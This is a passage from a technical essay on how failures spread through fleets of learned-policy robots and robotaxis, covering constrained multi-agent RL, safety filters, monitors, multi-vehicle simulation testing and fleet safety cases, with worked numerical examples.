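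The failures were milder than "up to 75%" suggests. The simulator chose each number of failures from zero to the maximum with equal probability, so a team of eight lost three robots on average, and about one run in seven had no failures. A failed robot also let go of the cylinder, whereas the failed drone stayed attached and added its weight to the load.

*MARLAS* (Pan, Manjanna and Hsieh, 2022) tested how a robot team performs when it loses communication. Five simulated robots had to collect data from the most valuable parts of a map without visiting places their teammates had already covered. Each robot estimated where the others were from what it could sense nearby and from messages sent by robots within range. The researchers cut the messages at step 20. Over 40 trials, robots that kept updating their estimates did almost as well as robots that could always communicate with the whole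 team. Robots that lost both the messages and the estimates did much worse.

Knowing about teammates made the team of data-collecting robots more robust. They had no shared object like the drones' load, which reflected every drone's contribution, so they could avoid repeating each other's work only by keeping track of each other. A robot's estimate of where an unseen teammate is also becomes vaguer over time, because the estimate allows for movement in any direction. A vague estimate is a less harmful error than a precise reading that the policy was never trained to use.

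The estimates could still mislead a robot whose teammate had failed out of sight. The robot would plan as if its teammate were still collecting data and might skip places no robot had visited. When Pan and colleagues simulated the loss of two robots out of three, the remaining robot went on to cover the valuable areas, but they show this as a single example and call the results preliminary. Their trials with small real boats did not test either kind of failure, because the boats only followed paths planned in advance.

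### Ninety-six robots and one policy

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a much larger group of real machines, 96 two-armed robots that each practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box at its own station. Six cloud servers ran the policy that controlled the robots' movements, and improved it using recordings of their attempts.

The servers updated the policy by supervised learning, not multi-agent reinforcement learning. They trained it to imitate the robots' own successful attempts, giving extra weight to successes in situations similar to those where robots had failed. The robots did not have to respond to one another and were connected only through the servers, the network and their shared policy.

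The run lasted almost seven hours, not counting a lunch break. The researchers logged 30 faults on 22 robots. Nineteen began in computing or the network, for example when a computer ran out of memory. Nine began in the robots' hardware, and in the other two cases a robot wasn't ready. The fleet lost 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours, or 1.3%, to these faults. In the ten minutes after a typical disruption, the fleet completed 99% as many attempts as in the ten minutes before, and that figure never dropped below 88% in the 14 disruptions that allowed a fair comparison.

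Suppose the program that controls one robot crashes halfway through packing a phone. Several parts of the design keep the damage local:

- The unfinished recording exists only at the robot's site, so it disappears without leaving anything in the training data.
- The servers take requests from a common queue. They process a batch when it is full or when the oldest request has waited long enough, so they do not wait for the missing robot.
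- The recovery software cannot tell whether a silent program has crashed or is merely slow, so it shuts the program down and starts a new one for the same robot.
- Every message carries the identity of the program that sent it. If an instruction meant for the crashed program arrives late, the new program discards it. Otherwise the robot might carry out a movement that suited a scene which no longer exists.

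Operators still had to reset the scene and repair broken hardware. In one case, a robot lost contact with a sensor at 11:24 and was working again by 11:37. The other robots kept running in the meantime.

The researchers replayed the robots' recorded timings under two simpler designs. If every policy update had waited for all the robots to finish an attempt, the fleet would have completed 33% as many attempts as it actually did. If each disruption had forced a five-minute restart of the whole system, the fleet would have completed 86% as many.

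Restarting everything becomes more costly as a fleet grows. If disruptions arrive at a rate of Λ per hour and each stops every robot for D hours, the share of time left for work is

1 / (1 + ΛD)

The fleet had 19 disruptions, or 2.76 an hour, if faults that began within two minutes of each other are counted as one disruption. If each disruption stopped the whole fleet for a five-minute restart, about 81% of the time would be left for work. With twice as many robots and twice as many disruptions, that would fall to about 68%. If only the affected robots stop, the expected loss stays at 1.3% for a fleet of any size, as long as each robot fails equally often and recovers equally quickly.

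The same grouping gives a rough upper limit on how far failures spread. If the first fault in each group caused all the others, then earlier faults caused 11 of the 30, and R would be 11/30, or about 0.37. The true figure is probably much lower. Four robots with consecutive numbers ran out of computer memory and stopped within two minutes of each other, which looks like a common cause. Those four had not returned to work when the run ended.

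The run did not test the worst failure such a fleet could have, a complete outage of the servers or the single link to them. Seventy-four robots had no faults at all, so evidently neither went down completely. Such an outage would have made all 96 robots run out of instructions, as Baidu's cars may have done in Wuhan. A robot arm at a table can usually stop when that happens, which is much safer than a car stopping in the fast lane of an expressway.

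A bad policy update could also affect every robot without crashing anything. In one test with 16 robots, training omitted the step that gives extra weight to relevant successes. The resulting policy succeeded in 64.2% of trials, down from 79.2% for the starting policy. The full method with all 96 robots reached 98.3%. Restarting a robot's program would not help if it loaded the same poor policy again.

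### Two warehouse fires

Ocado, a British online grocer, uses robots that drive on top of a dense grid of stored goods and pick items from below. Fires in two of its warehouses began with the robots or their equipment.

The first fire destroyed the warehouse at Andover in February 2019. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) gives the sequence of events from security camera footage. An electrical arc started the fire at 01:41 while a robot was charging. The detection system, which samples the air for smoke, did not detect it. An engineer saw the fire at 02:15, and the sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes while they tried to deal with the fire themselves. Staff called the fire service about an hour after the fire started.

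Ocado, its insurers and the fire service traced the fault to a charging unit, which set a robot's plastic lid alight (Euronews, 2019). The building burned for four days and was a total loss. Ocado put the cost at £100 million, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. The authority's first report lists more than 500 robots at the site, but its follow-up, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), lists more than 1,000.

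This was a cascade by the causal test, because one robot caught fire and presumably destroyed hundreds of others that would otherwise have kept working. But the failure spread as heat through a tightly packed grid rather than through bad decisions by the robots. It is unclear from the fire reports whether the robots' controllers were learned or conventionally programmed, but this hardly matters here because a better-trained policy would not have repaired the charging unit or kept the sprinklers on.

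The second fire, at Erith in London on 16 July 2021, did involve the robots' movements. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes it to a collision between three robots. Bateman (2021) reports in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* that about 100 firefighters attended with 15 engines. The Grocer reports that around 800 staff were evacuated. Nobody was hurt, and the site was operating again two days later.

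Ocado says the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid and credits its fire protection measures, many of which it introduced after a safety review in 2019. The contrast with Andover supports this, but the fires started differently and the staff responded differently, so the new measures may not explain the whole contrast.

The company did not explain in its statement why the robots collided or what kind of software controlled them. Two may have crashed and a third may have then run into them, which would be a small cascade. Or one error in shared traffic software may have sent all three to the same place.

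Conventional traffic software often reserves each piece of floor for one robot at a time. If such a system caused a collision, engineers could look for a specific fault, such as a reservation that ended too early or a wrong position reading. A learned policy might have no such fault to find. Its robots might collide because one of them stopped in a place where no robot had stopped during training.

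A crash under conventional software therefore cannot show how often a team of robots with learned policies would collide, or whether they would steer around a wreck. But it gives a fair idea of the consequences, because a collision on a crowded grid can start a fire under either kind of software.

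## Safety constraints, filters and monitors

Engineers can discourage dangerous behaviour during training, override unsafe actions during operation, and monitor the machines for signs of failure. Operators can also limit how many machines a single fault reaches. Most of these safeguards protect one machine, or one pair of machines, at a time. Whether they contain a failure in a group depends largely on what their designers assumed about neighbouring machines.

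### Putting a price on unsafe behaviour

A constrained Markov game sets a limit c on the expected safety cost J_C. A common way to train within that limit is to add a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price for each unit of cost. Training then maximises

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − c)

and adjusts the price after each round:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − c))

Here η sets how quickly the penalty for a collision changes. Suppose the limit is one collision in 100 trips, the policy currently has three, and η is 50. The penalty then rises by 50 × 0.02 = 1 point of reward per round. It keeps rising until it outweighs the reward the policy gains by driving fast, and falls once the collision rate drops below the limit.

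Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extended this approach to teams with two algorithms, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO. In MAPPO-Lagrangian, each agent judges an action by the extra reward it brings minus λ times the extra cost. In MACPO, each agent looks for the change to its policy that raises reward most, provided that

(current cost − limit) + (predicted change in cost) ≤ 0

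and that the new policy stays close to the old one. The agents update one after another, and each takes account of the changes the others have just made. If the two cars at the narrow gap updated at the same moment, both could conclude that it had become safe to go.

Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure improves reward and stays within every limit at each round. The practical version estimates costs from samples and treats their changes as linear, so it can still produce a policy that breaks a limit. When that happens, MACPO takes a step that only reduces cost. In simulated robots whose limbs had separate controllers, both algorithms quickly brought costs to nearly zero. Gu and colleagues left tests on physical machines to future work.

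*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) reports much less favourable results from a retest. Three simulated robots had to push a package to a goal without letting it touch an obstacle. The table gives the results as percentages of episodes with one obstacle in the way.

| Method | Reached the goal | Never touched the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no safety limit) | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
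| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the methods assign blame among the robots. When the package hits something, the older methods penalize every robot equally, including one that was pushing the right way. SafeDiSTL divides the penalty according to how strongly each robot's action influenced the violation. This requires a simulator that can calculate how a small change in one action would alter the rest of the episode. With three obstacles, even SafeDiSTL did both in only 3.5% of episodes.

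The designers of a competing method ran the retest on a task they chose. The MAPPO-Lagrangian they tested also resets its multiplier whenever an agent begins an update, so the penalty for violating constraints cannot build up throughout training. That may explain part of its poor result, but a method that works only on some tasks is still a weak basis for safety.

### Why an average can hide a crash

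Because the limit applies to the average collision rate, a fleet that makes 50,000 trips a day under a limit of one collision per 10,000 trips can go a month without a collision, have 150 in one evening, and still meet the limit.

Discounting makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007 of a crash. For a car that makes five decisions a second, step 500 comes 100 seconds into the trip. A policy that crashed at that point on every trip would satisfy a limit of 0.01 discounted crashes per trip. SafeDiSTL avoids this by counting the worst violation of the episode, whenever it occurs.

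Setting the limit c to zero, the obvious remedy, tends to make training unstable, as Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. Because cost is never negative, the weight on the safety term can then rise but never fall, so the safety term eventually outweighs everything else.

Their method, Def-MARL, replaces the price with a budget z for the cost of doing the task, such as time or energy. For each z, training looks for the policy that makes the larger of two numbers as small as possible:

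max( worst safety violation, task cost − z )

In Def-MARL, a policy with any safety violation has a positive score, however large its budget z is. When deployed, the agents look for the smallest budget that still keeps them safe. Because z is subtracted rather than used as a multiplier, a large value does not destabilise training. On small quadcopters, Def-MARL completed two cooperative tasks with a 100% safety rate, while conventional planners got stuck or behaved unsafely.

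Def-MARL still relies on a neural network to predict the worst violation, so it aims for zero violations but does not guarantee that it will reach zero. None of the training methods checks actions once the machine is running, so an attacker can raise a trained team's safety cost while its reward stays high, as Zhu and colleagues showed.

### A filter for one follower

A safety filter checks each action just before the machine carries it out. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that measures the remaining safety margin and is negative when the machine is outside the safe region. The filter allows only actions for which

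dh/dt ≥ −αh

The smaller the margin, the more slowly it is allowed to shrink. If α is 0.5 per second and the margin is 5 metres, it can shrink by at most 2.5 metres a second. Two seconds later it is at least 5 × e⁻¹, or about 1.8 metres, and it never reaches zero.

Take a car that has to stay 5 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel behind the car in front. With a gap s and a speed v, its margin is h = s − 5 − 1.5v. The gap changes at the difference between the two speeds, so the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

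acceleration ≤ (leader's speed − v + αh) / 1.5

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a leader travelling at 18 m/s. Then h is 5, and the limit is (−2 + 2.5) / 1.5, or about 0.3 m/s². If the learned policy outputs 1.5 m/s², the filter reduces it to 0.3. If the policy outputs a braking command, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a car travelling at 5 m/s cuts in at the same distance. The limit becomes (−15 + 2.5) / 1.5, so the follower has to brake at 8.3 m/s² immediately. A good car might manage that on dry tarmac, but not on a wet road. The filter's guarantee holds only while the machine can carry out the action the filter requires.

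Sensor errors can make the filter allow too much acceleration. If the gap is 40 metres but the sensor reads 45, the filter calculates a margin of 10 and allows an acceleration of 2 m/s², six times the correct limit. Subtracting the largest plausible error from every reading fixes this but makes the car keep a larger gap. Even if its mathematics is sound, a filter provides little protection against an observation attack when it reads the same falsified data as the policy.

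### Dividing the duty to avoid a collision

With several robots, the filter needs a margin for every pair, which means 3 margins for three robots and 190 for twenty. A central computer can find the smallest correction that satisfies all the conditions, but it needs every robot's position and proposed action. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that this calculation took 0.3 milliseconds with three agents and 16.9 milliseconds with twenty, when it used a third of the time available between actions.

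Decentralised filters divide each safety condition between the robots involved. If two robots approach each other with a margin of 1 metre and α is 1 per second, they may close at up to 1 m/s. Each robot limits its own approach to half of that, 0.5 m/s, without needing to know the other's planned motion. For a wall or a parked pallet, the robot must satisfy the whole condition itself.

Engineers can write a suitable h by hand for simple machines, but this is hard for a drone with limited thrust and many neighbours. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) introduced a method that trains a neural network to supply h, together with the controllers. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, criticise that method because it does not distinguish cooperating robots from obstacles. Without this distinction, a robot either treats every neighbour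 as an obstacle and is too cautious, or expects obstacles to give way and hits them.

GCBF+ represents the robots as a graph, with links between those close enough to sense each other. One network calculates the barrier function h from all the neighbours in range. A neighbour's influence fades to zero at the edge of that range, so h does not jump when a robot enters or leaves. When a sampled scene breaks the barrier condition, training adjusts the actions of both the robot and its neighbours. The division of responsibility between them is therefore learned and need not be equal.

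Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ with eight agents and tested it with up to 1,024. In simulations with over 1,000 agents, more than 80% avoided collisions, but a rate of 80% would still mean about 200 of 1,024 agents crashing. With simpler agents and more room, over 98% reached their goals safely among 128 obstacles. The simulator let agents continue after a collision, so the tests cannot show whether wrecks would have caused more crashes.

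A valid barrier of this kind provably protects a team of any size. The proof applies only if the network satisfies the barrier condition everywhere, which Zhang and colleagues consider difficult, if not impossible, to verify.

In tests on real quadcopters, six drones controlled by GCBF+ swapped places 32 times without a collision. From those 32 trials alone, the true collision rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. Another eight runs with large obstacles succeeded. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025), which also trains one policy for all drones, reports that every drone reached its goal safely in four sets of flights.

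### Training with a filter and then removing it

A policy trained with a filter may not learn to act safely without one. Gadipudi and colleagues trained simulated robots with a standard method while a filter corrected every dangerous action. When they removed the filter, 98% of episodes ended in a collision. During training, the policy had often chosen actions that would have caused a collision, but because the filter corrected them, it had not learned to avoid them.

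In one method, policies learn only from actions corrected by a safety filter. They also practise on invented near-collisions, copying what the filter would have done. After this training, policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes run without the filter. A policy trained with three agents had no collisions with up to eight, but with twenty it had collisions in 3.3% of episodes in random layouts.

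If a robot can change speed instantly and its policy breaks the barrier condition by at most ν metres a second, the margin never falls below −ν/α, so small errors do not add up over time. With ν at 0.1 and α at 0.5, the margin can fall 0.2 metres below zero, so a 0.3-metre buffer around each robot would prevent contact. For robots with momentum, the bound is too loose to be useful at the speed the controller runs, and Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests instead.

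Groups of three or five real drones flying without a filter reached their goals without touching anything in 17 of 18 flights. In simulation, robots that could observe the whole scene crashed in 7% to 8% of the hardest episodes, while those with local views never did. This resembles the result with three drones and a shared load, where knowing the teammates' states also worsened the results. However, the simulated robots with full views used a different kind of network from those with local views, so the extra information may not be the reason they crashed.

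### A following distance with a proof

On public roads, other drivers do not share a car's safety filter. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from researchers at Mobileye, argues that no car can be absolutely safe, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it. The paper instead proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It aims to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, though the car may still be involved in one. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same distinction.

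The minimum distance behind another car is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if that is negative. The rear car travels at vᵣ and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at its hardest, B, while the rear car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at no less than b.

With the same speeds as before, 20 and 18 m/s, and with ρ at 1 second, a at 2 m/s², b at 4 m/s² and B at 8 m/s², this gives

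d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 20.25 ≈ 61 metres

The car 40 metres behind its leader satisfies the barrier condition but is much too close by this rule, because the barrier uses only the leader's present speed and does not allow for an emergency stop. The required distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car could always brake at 8 m/s², it would drop to 31 metres.

A car that is too close to another has to make a "proper response", usually braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that when two cars meet head-on in one lane, they share the responsibility, and the safe distance is calculated on the assumption that both will brake. According to Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, such rules are appealing because the absence of collisions is a mathematical theorem if everyone complies.

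For a line of cars, the theorem would rule out a pile-up, because each car can stop in time even if the one ahead brakes as hard as it can. R, the number of further failures per failure, would then be zero for rear-end crashes. But black ice would make the assumption about b false for every car on that stretch at once, which would be a common-cause failure of the safeguard. The rule also does not make the line string-stable, since cars can keep a safe distance while a wave of braking grows as it passes back through the traffic.

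### When neighbours do not cooperate

In the earlier example, two robots each limit their approach to 0.5 m/s. If a fault makes one approach at 1 m/s, they close at 1.5 m/s and break the condition, even though the other robot keeps to its limit. GCBF+ has a similar weakness. Its barrier condition holds in use only if the other agents follow the policy they trained with, and an agent from a different training run might not.

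*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter filter, designed for the worst action a neighbour could take. Agents then don't need to cooperate, but they need more room. In the paper's example, drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart need 1 metre between them for either to be able to stay safe whatever the other does. For air taxis, which turn slowly and cannot hover in forward flight, the separation grows from 2,200 feet to 4,600.

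Even when nearby robots cooperate, they may have no way to avoid a collision. A robot in a narrow aisle can back away from a robot in front or move forward from one behind, but it cannot do both at once. Choi and colleagues simulated a case in which any two of three vehicles could have avoided colliding, but all three together could not. Researchers call this a "leaky corner". Finding every leaky corner requires analysing every combination of vehicles, which quickly becomes impossible as their number grows.

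Choi and colleagues address this by training vehicles to avoid crowds. Each vehicle loses reward when more than one neighbour is approaching within the range where conflicts can arise. The filter then deals with the most urgent neighbour first. They prove that a vehicle with at most one such neighbour has a safe action, but only from that vehicle's point of view. Its neighbours' manoeuvres may still interfere with one another.

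### Safe and stuck

A safety rule can also cause a standstill like the one at the narrow gap. If all the robots at a junction stop for each other, no margin shrinks and every filter's constraints are met, so the robots can wait there forever.

Deadlock shows up in tests as a high safety rate with few agents reaching their goals. One hand-written filter in the GCBF+ study braked as hard as possible whenever it found no safe action. Nearly all its drones avoided collisions, but many never reached their goals. With GCBF+, fewer agents reached their goals as the space became more crowded. Agents using a policy trained simply to reach goals and avoid collisions still arrived nearly 100% of the time, but they crashed more often.

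Robots can break a tie if something distinguishes them, such as a fixed order of priority. Gadipudi and colleagues add a sideways push to the controller that their policy copies, so that robots meeting head-on start to circle each other. Choi and colleagues aim to train a policy that avoids jams before they form. On a street, either approach works only if the other drivers respond as expected.

Safety tests for fleets need to count standstills as well as collisions, because two deadlocked robotaxis on a city street block everyone behind them. Deadlocks are less serious in a warehouse, which can send someone to free the robots.

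### Monitors and simpler controllers

A runtime monitor detects signs that a policy is failing without checking each action against a formula. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents one called Sentinel for robot arms whose policies plan several movements ahead. Each new plan overlaps the previous one, and if the overlapping parts repeatedly differ, the robot is probably behaving erratically. A separate model that interprets images checks whether the task is progressing, since a robot can act consistently without making progress. Sentinel doesn't need examples of failures for training, and Agia tested it in simulation and on a physical robot tucking in a chair.

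When a monitor detects a problem, a simpler controller can take over, but it must do so while there is still room to act. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, and it travels another 20 metres first if the monitor takes a second to detect the problem.

The backup can match or outperform the main planner in some respects. In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, a rule-based planner with a self-play policy as its backup scored higher than either the planner or the policy alone. However, switching between controllers can leave a system stuck. This sometimes happened with an earlier version of GCBF+ that alternated between a goal-seeking controller and a safe one, so Zhang and colleagues removed the switching.

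A monitor in one car can detect little of a failure that spans a fleet. A robotaxi waiting behind a stalled one is behaving correctly, so its monitor detects no fault. A false alarm shared across the fleet is also dangerous if the fallback is to stop. Unusual rain could trigger false alarms in every car's monitor and halt the whole fleet, even though each car followed its safety procedure.

Comparing cars with one another can also show whether their stops are connected. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 cars, each car blocks a lane for half an hour once every 100 days. If the stops were independent, about 0.2 cars would be stopped at any moment, and the chance of finding four or more would be about 1 in 15,000. Four stopped at once would therefore be good evidence of a connection, long before hundreds had stopped. A queue on one street would suggest a cascade or a local obstacle, while stopped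 cars scattered across a city would suggest a common cause or an overload.

### Containing a failure across a fleet

Some fleet-level measures are already in use. For example, Waymo has an alert for when requests to remote staff rise suddenly and withdraws cars before a storm, and the 96 packing robots are restarted separately.

How robotaxi operators release new software is unclear from public accounts. Web companies routinely give an update to a small share of users first, and the same approach could keep a faulty update from reaching every car. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 hours of driving, 20 cars driving for 50 hours each have a 63% chance of revealing it. At 150 hours each, the chance rises to 95%. A fault that appears only during a citywide power cut would probably go undetected in either trial.

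**Staggered updates can harm a jointly trained team.** While some robots run the old policy and others run the new one, some will meet partners they never trained with. If a share p of the robots has the new policy and they meet at random, the share of mixed meetings is 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% when p is 5% and half when p is 50%. If the new version has learned a different convention, the trial could cause collisions like those at the narrow gap. The developer would need to test mixed groups in simulation first, or update all the robots in one separate area together. Robotaxis trained to handle unfamiliar drivers should have less trouble.

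Letting machines operate without a network would address failures like the one suspected in Wuhan, but laboratory drones have not yet demonstrated this. The policies of GCBF+ and Gadipudi and colleagues need only local information, but in the laboratory flights a computer on the ground ran them and sent commands to the drones by radio. If that computer had crashed, every drone would have lost its controller at once.

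Limiting the number of vehicles in an area could reduce both the overload of remote staff and the spread of stoppages. In the earlier example, remote staff received 100 requests a minute but could answer only 60. Keeping at least 40% of the cars out of the affected area would have kept the queue from growing. Fewer cars would also leave more space around each stalled one, lowering R.

Zheng and colleagues tested such a limit, of about 8,800 vehicles, in the centre of a simulated city. Six outer districts controlled how much traffic they released into the centre, where flow increases as vehicles arrive, up to a point, then falls until hardly any can leave. With SafeDiSTL, vehicles completed 71% as many trips as without a limit, but the centre spent only 0.3% as much time above 8,800 vehicles. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian reduced the time above the limit by about as much, but vehicles completed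 fewer than half as many trips as without a limit.

The simulated districts controlled all the traffic, whereas a robotaxi company controls only its own cars. A company's cap could prevent its remote staff from being overwhelmed, but it would do little to ease traffic in a centre already full of other vehicles. The company would also have to turn away passengers on ordinary days to guard against a rare event, unless it could withdraw cars quickly when trouble began.

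## Testing, safety cases and rules for fleets

Many simulator tests place one automated car among scripted vehicles, which react to it crudely or not at all. These tests can't show what happens when two automated cars respond to each other. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*. In two tests against a scripted car, the automated car avoids a collision. When driving software controls both cars, with the same starting points and destinations, they hit each other.

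An automated car plans its path around a prediction of what its neighbour will do, but the prediction can become wrong once the neighbour reacts. Two cars trying to avoid each other may therefore steer into each other's path, like two people in a corridor who both step to the same side. Training a hostile driver to cause crashes doesn't reproduce this problem, because the hostile driver isn't trying to avoid the other car.

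### Tests with several automated cars

DoppelTest, which Huai and colleagues developed for Baidu's open-source Apollo software, puts pedestrians and several automated cars in one simulated scene. It uses a genetic algorithm to look for dangerous scenes. The algorithm starts with random scenes, keeps those that score best, and alters and recombines them to make new ones. A scene scores well if the cars collide or break traffic rules. Cavaleri and colleagues object that this kind of search can find the same fault many times and leave other behaviour untested.

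EVITA gives each scene three scores and searches for scenes with more interactions, greater differences from earlier scenes and fewer cars. Engineers can diagnose a failure more easily when fewer cars are involved.

EVITA counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path and something nearby, such as another car or a traffic light, probably explains the change. Apollo's own messages record when it replans and why. FrenetiX, an open-source planner from academic research, calculates a new path at every control cycle whether or not it needs one. For FrenetiX, EVITA therefore adds up the distances between the old and new planned positions at matching times:

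D = Σ | old planned position at time t − new planned position at time t |

It counts a change of plan only if D exceeds a threshold. It then sorts the changes into eight directions, such as left or backwards, which gives each scene a list of eight counts. A scene's difference score is the distance between its list and the most similar earlier list. If a scene has four changes to the left and three backwards, and the most similar earlier scene had one to the left and seven backwards, the score is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

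EVITA creates new scenes by moving a car up to 50 metres, changing its speed or destination, adding or removing cars, adjusting the traffic lights, or combining cars from two earlier scenes.

Cavaleri and colleagues ran EVITA and DoppelTest ten times on each of six maps. FrenetiX drove on five maps of suburban roads and highways, with two to eight cars in each scene. Apollo drove on one map of a street block in Sunnyvale, California, with two to five cars. Neither planner came from multi-agent training. FrenetiX generates many possible paths and picks one based on safety and comfort, using a neural network to predict how nearby vehicles will move. Apollo has separate modules for perception, planning and control. Any collisions between copies of either planner are therefore evidence about software designed for one car and installed in many. Most robotaxi fleets seem to use software of this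 kind, though the open-source Apollo is not necessarily the version in Baidu's robotaxis.

With FrenetiX, EVITA produced more interactions and more kinds of collision than DoppelTest on every map. With Apollo, it found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, while DoppelTest found 30 of 4 kinds. It also exposed more speeding and more failures at traffic lights. Most collisions in both settings happened at relative speeds of around 10 to 20 km/h.

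Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit this, but the Apollo results do not. On Apollo, DoppelTest produced slightly more kinds of interaction than EVITA but far fewer kinds of collision, so something else in EVITA's search must have helped. The cars' starting speeds don't explain the difference, because EVITA's results held up when its cars started from rest, as DoppelTest's do.

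The collision counts do not measure how often such cars would crash on a road, because EVITA searches for dangerous scenes rather than sampling ordinary traffic. It generated roughly 500 Apollo scenes per run, so about 1% of scenes ended in a collision if the 53 collisions are the total for ten runs, or about 10% if they are the average for a single run.

EVITA also tests only a small part of what can go wrong in a fleet. A FrenetiX scene lasts at most 20 seconds (200 steps of 0.1 seconds), which is far too short for a queue to build up at a remote assistance centre. Cavaleri and colleagues count collisions, speeding and failures at lights and stop signs, but not standstills, so they would miss two cars that wait for each other until the time runs out. A check for cars that stop making progress would be simple to add and would make the method much more useful for fleets.

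Every scene also used only one planner, because Apollo and FrenetiX each run in their own simulator. On a real street, cars from several companies meet, and some have newer software than others. With k versions on the road, there are k(k + 1)/2 possible pairs, counting pairs of cars that run the same version. If five companies each have two versions on the road, there are 55 pairs to test and 220 combinations of three cars.

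### What a quiet year can prove

Simulation can reveal a fault, but estimating how often a fleet will fail requires a record of real operation. Suppose that a fleet has run in a city for n days without a mass stop, and that each day independently has the same chance p of one. The chance of n quiet days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

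(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 365 days without a mass stop in one city, the upper limit is 3/365, or 0.8% of days. Such a record is therefore compatible with an underlying rate of three mass stops a year. If one mass stop has occurred in the n days, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

Showing that mass stops happen no more than once in ten years would take about 30 years in one city without one. Ten cities could provide the same evidence in three years, but only if their failures are independent. If all ten fleets depend on the same cloud service, a fault there would stop them together, so a day of operation in all ten cities counts as only one day of evidence about that fault.

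Distance driven is even less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that each car in a fleet drives 200 miles a day and the fleet covers a billion miles without a mass stop.

| Cars in the fleet | Days needed for a billion miles | Upper limit on mass stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% of days, or about one a year |
| 20,000 | 250 | 1.2% of days, or more than four a year |

For a type of crash that affects one car at a time and has never happened, a billion miles gives both fleets the same upper limit on the crash rate, three per billion miles. For a failure that stops every car at once, the larger fleet's billion miles are weaker evidence because they cover fewer days, storms, power cuts and software updates.

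Operators can stage a rare event to gather evidence instead of waiting for it to happen. They can cut the cloud connection to cars on a closed site, or send remote staff simulated requests at the rate of a real blackout. Suppose a city has a major power cut once every five years, and the fleet passes 30 independent drills. The rule of three then limits the chance of failing in a real power cut to about 10%, so a mass stop from that cause would happen no more than once in 50 years. This holds only if the drills resemble a real power cut, and they provide no evidence about causes that nobody thought to stage.

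### A safety case for a fleet

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It begins with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. A good one also records what would prove a claim wrong, so reviewers know what to look for.

For a single car, the main claim might be that it crashes less often than a careful human driver. For a fleet, an operator could also claim that, with at most 800 cars in the city, no single fault or outside event will close an emergency route for more than ten minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would have to decide what is acceptable. The table sketches how an operator might support the fleet claim.

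| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A car that loses its network or cloud service leaves the traffic lane by itself | Drills with the connection cut, including on bridges and expressways | The car needs an online map to find a place to stop |
| Remote staff answer within a minute during a citywide power cut | Staffing records and drills with simulated requests | Two cities need the same staff at once |
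| Crews clear every stranded car within an hour | Timed exercises in heavy traffic | The crews get stuck behind the cars |
| Emergency dispatchers can always reach someone who can move a car | Unannounced test calls | The hotline slows down when remote assistance is busy |
| The cars do not block one another or other companies' cars | Tests with several automated vehicles | A software update changes how a car gives way |

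An operator can estimate in advance how long recovery will take. If m crews each take t minutes to clear a car, they can clear m × T / t cars in T minutes. As a hypothetical example, six crews that each need half an hour per car can clear 12 cars in an hour. In the San Francisco blackout, people had to retrieve 63 Waymo cars by hand. Six such crews would need more than five hours to do that, and finishing in one hour would take 32 crews. An operator that can't afford that many crews has to reduce the number of cars that get stranded.

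The safety case also has to state the size of the fleet, because a system that works in a small pilot can become overloaded in a larger fleet. The operator would need to review it before each expansion.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the company that wants to operate the cars usually writes them. It may choose favourable evidence or leave out an awkward claim. An independent reviewer helps, but only with access to the logs and the power to reject the case. Comparing the claims with what happens on the road also helps. If the operator promises answers within a minute and a dispatcher spends 53 minutes on one call, as one did in San Francisco, the claim is false.

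### Four technical standards

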